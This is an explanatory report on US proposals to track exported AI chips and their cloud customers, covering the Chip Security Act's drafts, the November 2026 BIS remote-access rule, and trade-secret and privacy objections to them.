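# Privacy and trade-secret objections to mandatory tracking of AI chips and their customers

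## What the tracking rules would record and who would hold it

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's data center graphics processors are the best-known kind. The United States has restricted their export since 2022, mainly to keep them out of China, and Congress and the Commerce Department now want to track where the chips are after they are sold, who owns them and who rents their computing power. Chipmakers, data center operators, cloud customers and foreign governments object that such records would expose trade secrets and private data. The strength of that objection depends on what information the rules collect and who holds it. The two main instruments collect quite different information. They are the Chip Security Act, a bill close to passage in early December 2026, and a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026.

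### From the designer to the cloud customer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued the first AI chip controls on 7 October 2022 and reinforced them a year later. BIS said the controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips that are "critical for military advantage". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a broader aim of limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier AI models, including civilian ones.

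Court cases give some idea of how many chips smugglers try to move. In March 2026 the Justice Department accused three people, two American and one Chinese, of conspiring to get 600 export-controlled Nvidia processors worth $170 million into China. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites the case in support of the bill. A week before those charges, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

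A chip passes through several hands before anyone uses it. Nvidia designs it and a contract manufacturer fabricates it. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others buy finished servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Chips also reach customers through distributors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that there are only a few large distributors, which rarely sell to end customers and instead supply many small resellers around the world. The chips end up in a data center, whose operator may use them or rent them to cloud customers in other countries. Those customers may in turn train or run models for somebody else.

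Nvidia knows to whom it sold a chip, but not necessarily who has it after two resales. Current law largely allows for this. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips. An exporter must inquire when a transaction shows warning signs, which BIS calls "red flags", and may not deliberately avoid learning inconvenient facts. The November rule, discussed below, works through this knowledge standard.

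The government already collects some of this information. License applications list quantities and end users. Before a shipment leaves, the exporter must also file its details in an electronic system shared by BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service, which keep the filings confidential for commercial and national-security reasons. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that these filings show what an exporter has shipped over time, not what is in a given building today, and the general recordkeeping rules do not require inventory logs. The Data Center Validated End User authorization, a kind of pre-approval for trusted facilities, did require inventory logs and semi-annual reports, but BIS abolished it in the November rule, according to the National Law Review (2026).

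### Location, ownership, customers

"Chip tracking" can mean at least three things. Tracking location means knowing where a chip is, which could be as broad as the country or as specific as the rack. Tracking ownership means knowing which company legally owns the chip and who that company's parent is. Tracking customers means knowing who uses the chip remotely, which can change daily even when the chip's location and owner don't.

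Avellar and Grunewald divide the field slightly differently, into end-location, end-user and end-use verification, and their end-user category takes in both the companies that acquire chips and those that merely access them. For enforcement that grouping makes sense. For privacy the two need separating, because a data center operator that buys export-controlled hardware can expect the US government to take an interest in it, whereas a customer who rents a few servers for a month may never have dealt with an American company at all. (End use, meaning what the customer actually computes, is a further and more intrusive kind of information. Neither instrument makes anyone log it routinely, though both come near it in places.)

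Tracking individual chips relies on attestation. During manufacture, the chipmaker places a secret key inside the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Later, a verifier sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, often together with a measurement of the software that controls the chip, and the verifier checks the signature against the certificate. A valid signature shows that this particular chip produced the response and, since the number was new, that the response was not copied from an earlier check. Avellar and Grunewald note that current AI chips can do this.

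Attestation is harder to fake than a serial-number sticker, because moving a secret key out of a chip is much harder than moving a label. In the Super Micro case, as Avellar and Grunewald recount the indictment, the defendants set up non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, complete with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant impersonated an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. A signed answer from a chip identifies only the device, with no address, owner's name or customer's name. To locate the chip, a verifier needs more information, such as how long the signed answer takes to arrive. Because the chip signs with the same key for years, anyone who collects its answers can link them. That is useful for an auditor, and it is also the beginning of a chip registry (a record of individual chips with their owner, location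 or user).

### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) as H.R. 3447 on 15 May 2025. The Senate counterpart is S. 1705. The bill has since been rewritten several times, and its data clauses have changed enough that an objection to one version may not apply to another. Three later versions are relevant here. The first is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a full replacement text from July 2025. The second is the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, but by voice vote according to Bloomberg Government. The third is the U.S. House of Representatives'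 *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered for the annual defense bill in June 2026.

At the center of all of them is the "chip security mechanism" that Commerce must require for exported AI chips. An earlier text on the website of the House Select Committee on China defined the term only as some security mechanism in software, firmware, hardware or physical form. The July 2025 draft added a list of examples:

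- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiaries that all its chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification, in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place times the chip's signed reply;
- other mechanisms that Commerce judges good enough.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal expertise but quotes the March committee text at length, stresses that the four entries on the list are alternatives and that Commerce chooses among them. The June 2026 version keeps all four and lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and company. It also renames the company certifications "attestations", which is unfortunate because the same word is used for a chip's cryptographic signature, which has nothing to do with a manager's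 signed letter about an inventory.

These alternatives differ greatly in what they collect, and on-site inspection, the least technical, collects the most. Avellar and Grunewald would have the company hand over its export license, its end-use statement, an inventory with serial numbers, a facility layout or rack map, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff guiding the inspectors. With a company certification, the government receives one sentence and the company keeps the inventory list. To qualify under the June version, the company must keep continuous and secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Commerce may also accept certifications from other entities it considers reliable. A ping produces a device identity, a time and an upper limit on distance.

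The July 2025 version required the mechanisms to "implement location verification". The March and June 2026 versions instead require them to allow reliable verification of whether a chip "has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern, which means a country under a US arms embargo or another country that Commerce adds. In principle, the newer requirement needs only a yes-or-no answer, so a mechanism could satisfy it by showing only that a chip is somewhere outside China.

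#### The duty to report

The July 2025 draft required anyone holding an export license or other authorization to report promptly to BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was somewhere other than the location given in the application, that it had gone to a different user, or that someone had tampered with it.

The March 2026 text replaced this with a trigger based on the mechanism's results. As Rehman quotes it, Commerce must write a rule that includes a duty to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for checking or repair. Evidence of tampering also triggers the duty. Under the June version, Commerce's rule "may include" this duty but does not have to.

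This is narrower than the 2025 wording in that a chip no longer triggers a report when it passes from one Malaysian company to another and stays in Malaysia, because no destination of concern is involved. It is also wider, because a chip that loses its connection for innocent reasons might trigger a report if nobody repairs the connection in time. BIS would therefore receive some reports that have nothing to do with smuggling, and would learn something from each about the operations of a law-abiding data center.

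#### The power to keep a record

This clause is the most important one for the privacy dispute, and its wording has barely changed. Commerce may verify the ownership and location of exported chips. It may also keep a record of covered products that includes "the location and current end-user of each such product", and require others to supply the information for it. The clause does not oblige Commerce to do any of this. Rehman, unlike the privacy critics, objects that the record should be mandatory, so that it could later help verify an international treaty.

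The clause is hard to reconcile with the narrower wording on diversion, because a mechanism that yields only "not in China" cannot fill a register with the location and current user of every chip. Commerce would have to get that information in some other way. In the July 2025 draft, only holders of a license or other export authorization had to supply information for the record. The June 2026 version makes collection easier by letting Commerce ask any person involved in a covered product's "design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export, or licensed transfer". That includes the chip designer, the server builder, the reseller and, very probably, the data center operator.

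Neither version defines "location" or "current end-user". If the end user is the company that runs the chips, the record would be a list of data center operators, many of whom BIS could already name from export filings. If it is whoever is computing on the chips that week, the record would be a list of cloud customers, which somebody would have to keep updating. Much of the later argument depends on what these terms mean, and Commerce would have to define them by regulation.

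#### The protective clauses

The Act's confidentiality clause applies only to *enhanced* mechanisms, the second generation that Commerce may require some years after enactment. In its work on these, Commerce "shall prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk." The clause does not cover the first generation of mechanisms or the record. The June 2026 version adds some softer protection for the first generation. Commerce must consult privacy and cybersecurity experts, invite public comment on how companies should share information securely, and explain how its regulations would work in countries with privacy laws or data localization laws, which require certain data to stay inside the country. That version also brings the Act under the confidentiality section of the general export control statute, though how well that section protects information is a separate question.

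Under the kill-switch clause, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch (which disables the chip remotely) or geofencing (which stops it from working outside a permitted area). Commerce therefore could not cite the Act as an order to install kill switches, but the clause does not forbid them or remove any power Commerce holds under other laws. Similar wording covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully" undermine cybersecurity (the July 2025 draft lacked "meaningfully") and, in the June version, the application of any of these requirements to chips inside the United States. Both protective clauses appear in the versions before and after the committee's March version, so that version very probably contained them too.

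The July 2025 draft of the bill, which prints old and new wording together, shows "workload verification methods" among the things for Commerce to study, meaning checks on what a chip is computing. The June 2026 version also drops that phrase. Commerce may still study "any other method" that prevents unauthorized use, which could include workload verification.

#### Where the bill stands

By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 4 December, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman and the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the final package. Her unnamed sources spoke of "minimal changes" and expected the text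 within days. The text was not yet public, so the June version is the best guide to what Congress will vote on, though individual words such as "may" and "shall" could still have changed. Eastland describes the requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which fits the list of alternatives.

She also reports that another measure in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, has provisions against Chinese AI firms remotely accessing chips in overseas data centers. If those provisions become law, the statute may also cover customer identity.

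The bill would take time to produce any data. Under the June version, Commerce would report to Congress 210 days after enactment, propose regulations after 270 days and have a year from enactment to issue the final rule. If the bill were signed in December 2026, the final rule would be due in late 2027. Private tracking may start sooner. Eastland reports that Nvidia will require smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits.

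The Act also does not specify who would hold the location data in the meantime. Avellar and Grunewald name three candidates for carrying out checks: BIS, the exporting company and an independent auditor accredited by BIS. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's interim final rule deals mainly with the customer. Earlier controls applied to physical shipments, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip might still rent the same chip in a third country. According to the agency's announcement (BIS, 2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule to prevent such rentals. It took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

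A supplier now needs a license to send AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) to restricted-country companies. Those are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 TPP, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips. Data centers that share resources and workloads over a network count as one.

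A supplier must look at the data center's customers to show that it lacks the forbidden knowledge. According to the National Law Review, BIS expects the supplier to obtain and keep records of the data center's own know-your-customer checks, including whether restricted-country persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the supplier must be able to produce this information. The first holder of these records is therefore a private company one step up the supply chain, which often has a commercial interest in knowing who its buyers' customers are. Neither summary describes a prescribed format, so a cautious supplier might ask for names while a less cautious one might accept a signed assurance that the checks took place.

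A data center can refuse to share its customer list, but the refusal counts as a red flag. Katten writes that BIS will presume the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the red flag before shipping. This pressure is indirect but probably quite effective. An operator in Germany breaks no American rule by withholding its customer list, but it may find that nobody will sell it chips without a license.

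The checks continue after delivery. If a data center begins to provide restricted computing power with chips it already has, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs authorization, even if the current owner took no part in the original sale. Operators that were already serving restricted-country companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a license.

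The rule also reaches beyond the direct customer to a company outside the restricted countries that trains models for a restricted-country company or provides models to one. An operator therefore has to ask what its customers are doing and for whom, and the answers come close to end-use information. The law firm Katten advises operators to obtain statements of use from customers and to track how much computing power each customer group receives across linked sites, which is a sensible way to stay below a threshold. But a running log of computing power per customer is about as commercially sensitive as anything in this field.

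Some customer data does go to BIS directly. The rule exempts computing power used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, but the supplier must then file the customer's identity, the total TPP provided and the checks it performed. (Katten warns that the rule's preamble appears to give recommender operators only 90 days before they need a license, so the scope of the exemption is uncertain.)

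The only regular report to the government covers companies that BIS has less reason to suspect. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license because Washington sees a high risk of diversion there. A recipient with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the exporter reports to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The National Law Review lists the fields: the parties and their ultimate parents, the ultimate destination and any additional end users, the export classification, the product name and stock code, the total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date. The report does not include serial numbers, so BIS would learn that a certain company received 500 chips of a certain model in Malaysia but could not identify any of them if it later turned up in Shenzhen.

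The table sets the Act's June 2026 version beside the November rule and the filings that came before both.

| Instrument | Data fields | Custodian | Event that sends the data to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing export filings | Parties, quantities, destination, end user | BIS, Census Bureau and customs service | License application; electronic filing before each export |
| Act: on-site audit or inventory | Chips present at the approved site; in practice serial numbers, rack map and shipping logs | Open: BIS, exporter or auditor | A failure to confirm non-diversion, if Commerce adopts a reporting duty; at once if BIS inspects |
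| Act: company certification | Statement that all chips are accounted for; the inventory behind it | Company for the inventory; recipient of the statement left to Commerce | Periodic statement, if Commerce is the recipient; a failure to confirm, as above |
| Act: ping-based check | Device identity, time, limit on distance | Open: whoever runs the landmark server or collects its results | A failure to confirm, as above; evidence of tampering |
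| Act: optional record | Location and current end user of each product | Commerce | A demand from Commerce to anyone in the supply chain |
| November rule: customer diligence | The data center's customer checks, including restricted-country ownership or control | Supplier and data center | A request from BIS; a license application |
| November rule: recommender exemption | Customer, total TPP provided, checks performed | BIS, with the supplier's own copy | The supplier's claim to the exemption |
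| November rule: monthly report on US-headquartered recipients in five countries | Parties and ultimate parents, destination, additional end users, classification, product and stock code, TPP, quantity, date | BIS, with the exporter's own copy | Any covered transaction; due on the first business day of the next month |

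## The objection from commercial secrecy

Chipmakers, distributors and data center operators try to hide much of this information from one another. A chipmaker doesn't want its rivals to know which customers get the newest chips first. A distributor doesn't want to tell the manufacturer too much about its buyers, because the manufacturer could sell to them directly. A data center operator's competitors would like to know whom it serves and how much computing power each client rents. The strongest form of the secrecy objection is that a complete record would put in one place what rivals can now only piece together, and that a leak could not be undone. Law-abiding companies would bear that risk permanently to help catch smuggling by others.

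### Which of these facts are trade secrets

Since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, owners of trade secrets have been able to sue under federal law, which covers almost any business or technical information that meets two conditions. First, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so a valuable client list that circulates without restriction does not qualify. Second, the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The existence of a building that anyone can see from the road does not meet this second condition.

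A company can give its customer list to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement without losing trade-secret protection, because it has still taken reasonable measures to keep the list secret. Trade-secret status mainly protects the owner against people who steal or misuse the information. It does not give the owner a general right to refuse a lawful government demand. Calling a customer list a trade secret therefore does not show that BIS is barred from collecting it, but it does give the agency a good reason to handle the list carefully.

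Customer lists are probably the best candidates for trade-secret protection. A rival who knew an operator's clients, and how much each one rented, would know whom to call and roughly what to offer. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, reports that data center developers want to keep potential tenants' identities confidential, along with financing terms and engineering designs. Nondisclosure agreements are the sort of reasonable measure that trade-secret law requires owners to take to keep information secret. American courts do not protect every customer list, though, and a list of names that anyone could compile from press releases has a weaker claim than figures on how much each customer rents.

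Information about chip allocations (who gets how many, and when) is valuable while supply is short. If a cloud company learns that a competitor will receive 20,000 of the newest processors in March, it knows roughly when to expect a competing service. The information quickly loses value, since last year's deliveries mostly support services already on sale. But the November rule requires monthly reports for some shipments, and these reach BIS within weeks, while the information is still current.

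Prices are at least as sensitive as allocations, but tracking puts them least at risk, since neither those monthly reports nor the Chip Security Act's optional record would include them. An inspector might still see prices by accident, for example on an invoice filed with the shipping papers, but a company can black out the figures. The sensitivity of prices is therefore a weak argument against tracking itself.

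The location of a finished data center is hard to call a trade secret, because a large one needs land, power and permits. An unannounced site has a stronger claim to secrecy, since sellers of neighboring land could raise their prices if they knew who was buying. An address also doesn't reveal whose chips are inside or how many there are. Competitors would very much like to know the size of an AI developer's cluster (a group of chips linked to work on one task), because it limits how large a model the developer can train there in a given time.

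The November rule makes operators work out something close to cluster size, because its threshold counts restricted-country customers' computing power across linked sites. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 processors, or five racks of its GB200 systems, would exceed the threshold. An operator with even one mid-sized Chinese client therefore has to track that client's computing power.

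Expansion plans may have the strongest case for secrecy after customer lists, because outsiders cannot observe them. The rule covers them too, since a supplier must consider the computing power a data center will provide as well as what it provides today.

### Who would learn what

If the records leaked, rivals could use them to win customers and investors could use them to trade. Data center developers already defend their secrecy agreements with local governments partly as a way to avoid "running afoul of insider trading rules", according to Tom's Hardware's *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*. News that a listed company is about to take a very large site can move its share price, and anyone who knows early could trade on it illegally. Chip records would create the same opportunity, because an official reading the monthly reports would see part of Nvidia's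 sales in Southeast Asia before Nvidia published its quarterly results.

Rivals and investors would get the information only if the custodian failed to protect it, but some tracking arrangements would give it to suppliers by design.

#### The chipmaker as custodian

Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Nvidia's processors in large numbers and also design their own AI chips, so they are both customers and competitors of Nvidia. Nvidia already knows what it sold to each of them. If Nvidia ran the tracking servers, it would also learn where each chip ended up, when it first came online and when its owner moved or retired it.

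If Google kept expanding its data centers in one region while the number of Nvidia chips there stayed flat, Nvidia could guess that Google was filling the new space with its own chips, and could adjust its prices or delivery dates. This objection is an inference from the companies' commercial positions, and Google is not known to have raised it publicly.

The tracking that Nvidia has announced so far would not create this conflict. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, describes a requirement for certain cloud providers outside the United States, and Eastland's account specifies smaller ones. Those companies mostly do not design chips. They have another reason for caution, though, because Nvidia has invested in some AI cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, that compete in the same market.

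How much Nvidia would learn also depends on what data its software sends back. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance across several data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country the chips were in. The country alone would add little to what Nvidia knows from its sales records. Performance data is more sensitive because it can show that a cloud company's chips are unused and demand is weak, which would give a supplier an advantage in the next negotiation. A chipmaker could avoid much of the problem by collecting only the country and leaving the performance data with the customer, or by letting someone else run the servers that receive the data.

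#### The supplier's questions about customers

The November rule creates a more immediate conflict because it is already in force. The supplier who must ask about a data center's customers may be a chipmaker, a server builder or a distributor. A server builder that learned who rents space in a data center could offer to sell those clients their own servers. A distributor must ask its buyers about their clients, and it may have to pass the answers to a manufacturer that could then do without the distributor.

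The seriousness of this objection depends on how much the supplier has to see, and the law firms describe that differently. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must ask whether a data center's customers are restricted-country companies. An operator could answer "none" or "two, and together they are below the threshold" without naming anyone. According to the *Toaster* article in the National Law Review, the supplier collects the data center's own customer screening and can hand it to BIS. The supplier would then have the client list unless the operator removed the names first.

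Nvidia's sales policy suggests that the shorter answer can work in practice. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has indicated it will not sell to customers who rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies. Nvidia can apply that policy by asking each customer for one percentage, without learning who the customer's clients are.

But a supplier given only a percentage has to trust the operator who reports it, and BIS presumes that a supplier knows of a violation when a data center will not provide enough information. A cautious supplier will therefore want more detail, and may even have to ask about customers further down the chain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that an acceptable customer may be training or providing models for a restricted-country company, so suppliers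 need to look at that customer's business as well.

The rule's text does not cover data centers inside the United States, as the National Law Review article explains, so it gives suppliers no reason to ask operators there about their clients.

The law firms have mostly treated these questions as a compliance task. Jones Day's alert does not discuss how a supplier should protect the answers it receives. WilmerHale's main legal doubt is whether BIS has the authority, because BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service was not subject to its rules and had supported a bill that would give it the power to regulate remote access. Morrison Foerster encourages data center operators and cloud providers to consider raising concerns before the comment period ends, and singles out the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues. No operator or distributor seems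 to have complained in the press about revealing clients to a supplier, though some may have done so in comments to BIS or may still do so.

### What the industry has put in writing

The industry has said surprisingly little about trade secrets in opposing the Chip Security Act, given how much is in theory at stake. On 21 July 2025, seven technology trade associations wrote to the chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the bill as it stood. The signatories included the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents chipmakers, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Their letter does not mention trade secrets, confidential business information or privacy.

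The associations objected mainly that nobody had tested the technology. They wrote that demonstrations in controlled settings do not show that a location system would work for tens of millions of chips and servers, or against people trying to defeat it. They pointed out that many data centers have intermittent internet access or none, so they could not answer a remote location check. They also warned that unproven security features could make chips less reliable and introduce vulnerabilities, and that the bill would damage trust in American technology. Instead, they proposed more money for export enforcement and a feasibility review led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

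The letter comes closest to the secrecy objection where it complains of "burdensome notification and reporting requirements", but that complaint is about the work of reporting. The letter doesn't claim that the reports would reveal anything valuable.

The SIA made much the same case in a March 2026 statement, which DQIndia printed in full as *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*. The association's president, John Neuffer, rejects blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warns of cost and lost trust abroad. He doesn't mention customer lists or any other trade secret, although for months the bill had contained a power to record each chip's location and end user.

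DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published the week before the committee considered the bill, warns that a government mandate would raise questions about the "security, reliability, and privacy" of American technology. The concern is how foreign buyers would see American products, and the article accepts that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are.

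The industry's preferred argument has meanwhile become weaker. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview and notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Foster also said that the company never put this in writing, so the claim rests on the word of one of the bill's supporters. But Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking software for some customers also suggests that tracking is feasible. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found ping-based tracking to be the cheapest option.

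Nvidia also argues that there is little diversion for tracking to catch. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion of controlled American products was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has ("a drop in the ocean" in Infobae's Spanish version). If that is right, tracking might not justify even a small loss of secrecy. But this argument is about the benefit of tracking, and Nvidia could make it even if the records contained no secrets.

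The industry has real secrets but did not mention them. Its lobbyists may have thought it would look bad to ask for secrecy about buyers in a debate about smuggling. The associations also represent companies on both sides of the supplier conflict, so they could not easily complain that one member would spy on another. A chipmaker can already send customer details to BIS in a license application, with some legal protection, which makes it awkward to argue that BIS must never see them.

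These explanations are guesses, but the silence is still evidence about chipmakers' priorities. If they had thought location checks would expose their most valuable information, they would very probably have said so in a letter written to stop the bill. The secrecy objection therefore deserves fairly little weight against a basic location check. The silence is much weaker evidence about the November rule, which came later and covers customer information. The burden of that rule also falls heavily on foreign data centers, which neither document claimed to represent.

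### The 2021 request for supply-chain data

Chip companies have openly fought to keep customer information secret before. During the global chip shortage, the Commerce Department wanted to know where the bottlenecks were and whether anyone was hoarding chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Request for Public Comments* (2021), published on 24 September, asked companies throughout the supply chain to answer a long questionnaire by 8 November.

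The Commerce request covered most of the items in dispute today. It asked chipmakers to name the top three customers for the products with the largest backlogs and to estimate each customer's share of that product's sales. It also asked for sales, inventories, delivery times, plans to add capacity, and how companies divided up their supply when demand was too high. A company could file a confidential version alongside a public one. BIS promised not to publish the confidential material and to protect it from disclosure, provided that the company marked it properly and justified the secrecy.

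That promise did not satisfy the chipmakers. Sylvia Fang, general counsel of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of chips for Apple, Nvidia and many others, told reporters in October 2021 that the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Taiwan's economics ministry said the island's chipmakers would not provide trade secrets without their customers' consent. One investor went to court to stop TSMC from giving customers' names to foreign governments.

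South Korea's government objected to the scope of the request. eeNews Analog relayed a Reuters report in which a ministry source said that, if everything leaked, it would be "really easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another". A buyer who could see each chipmaker's stocks, spare capacity and dependence on its largest customers would know how hard to bargain.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the heads of the major chipmakers and threatened to compel answers under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. The companies then responded but left out the most sensitive information. TSMC said that its response disclosed no customer-specific information, Gadgets 360 (2021) reported. Samsung also gave no customer information, citing its contracts and consultations with Commerce, according to Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data*. China Daily (2021),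 a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the story, wrote that TSMC had reportedly left most of the form blank.

Commerce had given way on the central point. It let companies describe their sales by industry instead of naming customers, according to ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC*. The Korean companies also filed their key information confidentially.

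The U.S. Department of Commerce still got useful data from companies. Its *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports more than 150 responses, including from nearly all the major chip producers, and praises their quality. The department published medians and totals, showing for instance that buyers' typical inventories of the scarcest chips fell from 40 days in 2019 to fewer than five in 2021. It was also going back to companies whose answers were less complete than their peers', so it had not obtained everything it wanted.

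A compromise was therefore workable in 2021, but only because Commerce was trying to find bottlenecks. An official can do that with a median, without knowing whose warehouse is empty. Finding 600 smuggled processors requires information about those specific processors, which average figures for Malaysia don't provide.

Part of the November rule is closer to the 2021 case. Its threshold is a total, so an operator could report that total and leave out its other clients, much as Samsung left out its customers' names.

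The rule may also revive a problem behind Samsung's refusal. Confidentiality agreements commonly let a company disclose what the law requires, but that exception would have been little help to Samsung in 2021, because the request was voluntary. A German data center is in a similar position today. No American law orders it to answer its supplier's questions, so its contracts may forbid it to give the answers the supplier needs. The operator can write an exception into new contracts, but for existing ones it may have to ask each client for permission.

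A data center hiding a large Chinese client also has a strong reason to report a false total, whereas a chipmaker had little to gain from misstating its inventory in 2021. Commerce could also tolerate some errors in a median. Somebody would have to check the data center's total against its full customer list, and with ordinary auditing methods that person would see the names.

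## The objection from customer privacy and foreign distrust

The data center's customers, whose names an auditor would see, have their own objections. A company that rents computing power in Frankfurt or Kuala Lumpur may not want the US government to know that it trains AI models, and may suspect that the government will ask for more than its name. Foreign buyers who share that distrust can order their chips from another supplier. American industry groups have pressed this last point hardest because it means that privacy concerns could reduce sales.

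### Identifying cloud customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, made an early and detailed case for checking who rents AI chips. Cloud companies would verify the identity of their largest customers, much as banks do. These would be customers whose total computing operations exceeded a threshold, and a cloud company can easily calculate that total because it bills by the chip-hour. The company would keep records on these customers and report to the government any that matched the government's high-risk profile.

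Egan and Heim write that controlling access through the cloud does not "require privacy trade-offs", because cloud companies already know how much computing each customer uses. This argument is stronger for usage than for identity, since American cloud companies had no duty to verify who their customers were, as Egan and Heim point out. A privacy advocate could object to the reporting even if the company collected nothing new, because information in a billing system can do more harm once a government has it.

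The rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024 would have gone much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. Commerce mainly wanted to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously, so the identity checks would have applied no matter how much computing power a customer rented. They would have covered free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks (which store copies of websites close to their visitors) as well as AI chips.

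At a minimum, a cloud company would have had to collect each customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, means and source of payment, and the internet addresses used to reach the account. For a corporate customer, it would have had to collect the same data on the beneficial owners, meaning any individual who exercised substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. Cloud companies would have had to verify the identities of only foreign customers, but they needed the basic data from everyone to find out who was foreign. Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. A separate clause would have required a cloud company to tell Commerce when it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could lead to the training of a large AI model usable for malicious hacking.

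The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, supported the aim but argued that these AI reports would break the law. The Stored Communications Act bars companies that offer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to a government agency without a subpoena, court order or warrant, with a few exceptions, such as emergencies. The group wrote that Commerce could not override the Act by regulation. It also thought the definition of a dangerous model was so vague that a foreigner training almost any large model might be reported.

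The group saw a serious privacy problem, but no such legal problem, with the records that companies would keep themselves. Companies would have had to keep a foreign customer's details, including the time and internet address of every visit, for two years after the account closed or was last used. Anyone who obtained these records could work out when a dissident logged in and roughly from where. Americans would have faced a smaller risk. They would often have needed a passport or green card to prove their status, and the group expected many companies to keep copies in case of an audit. It asked Commerce to require companies to destroy those copies promptly.

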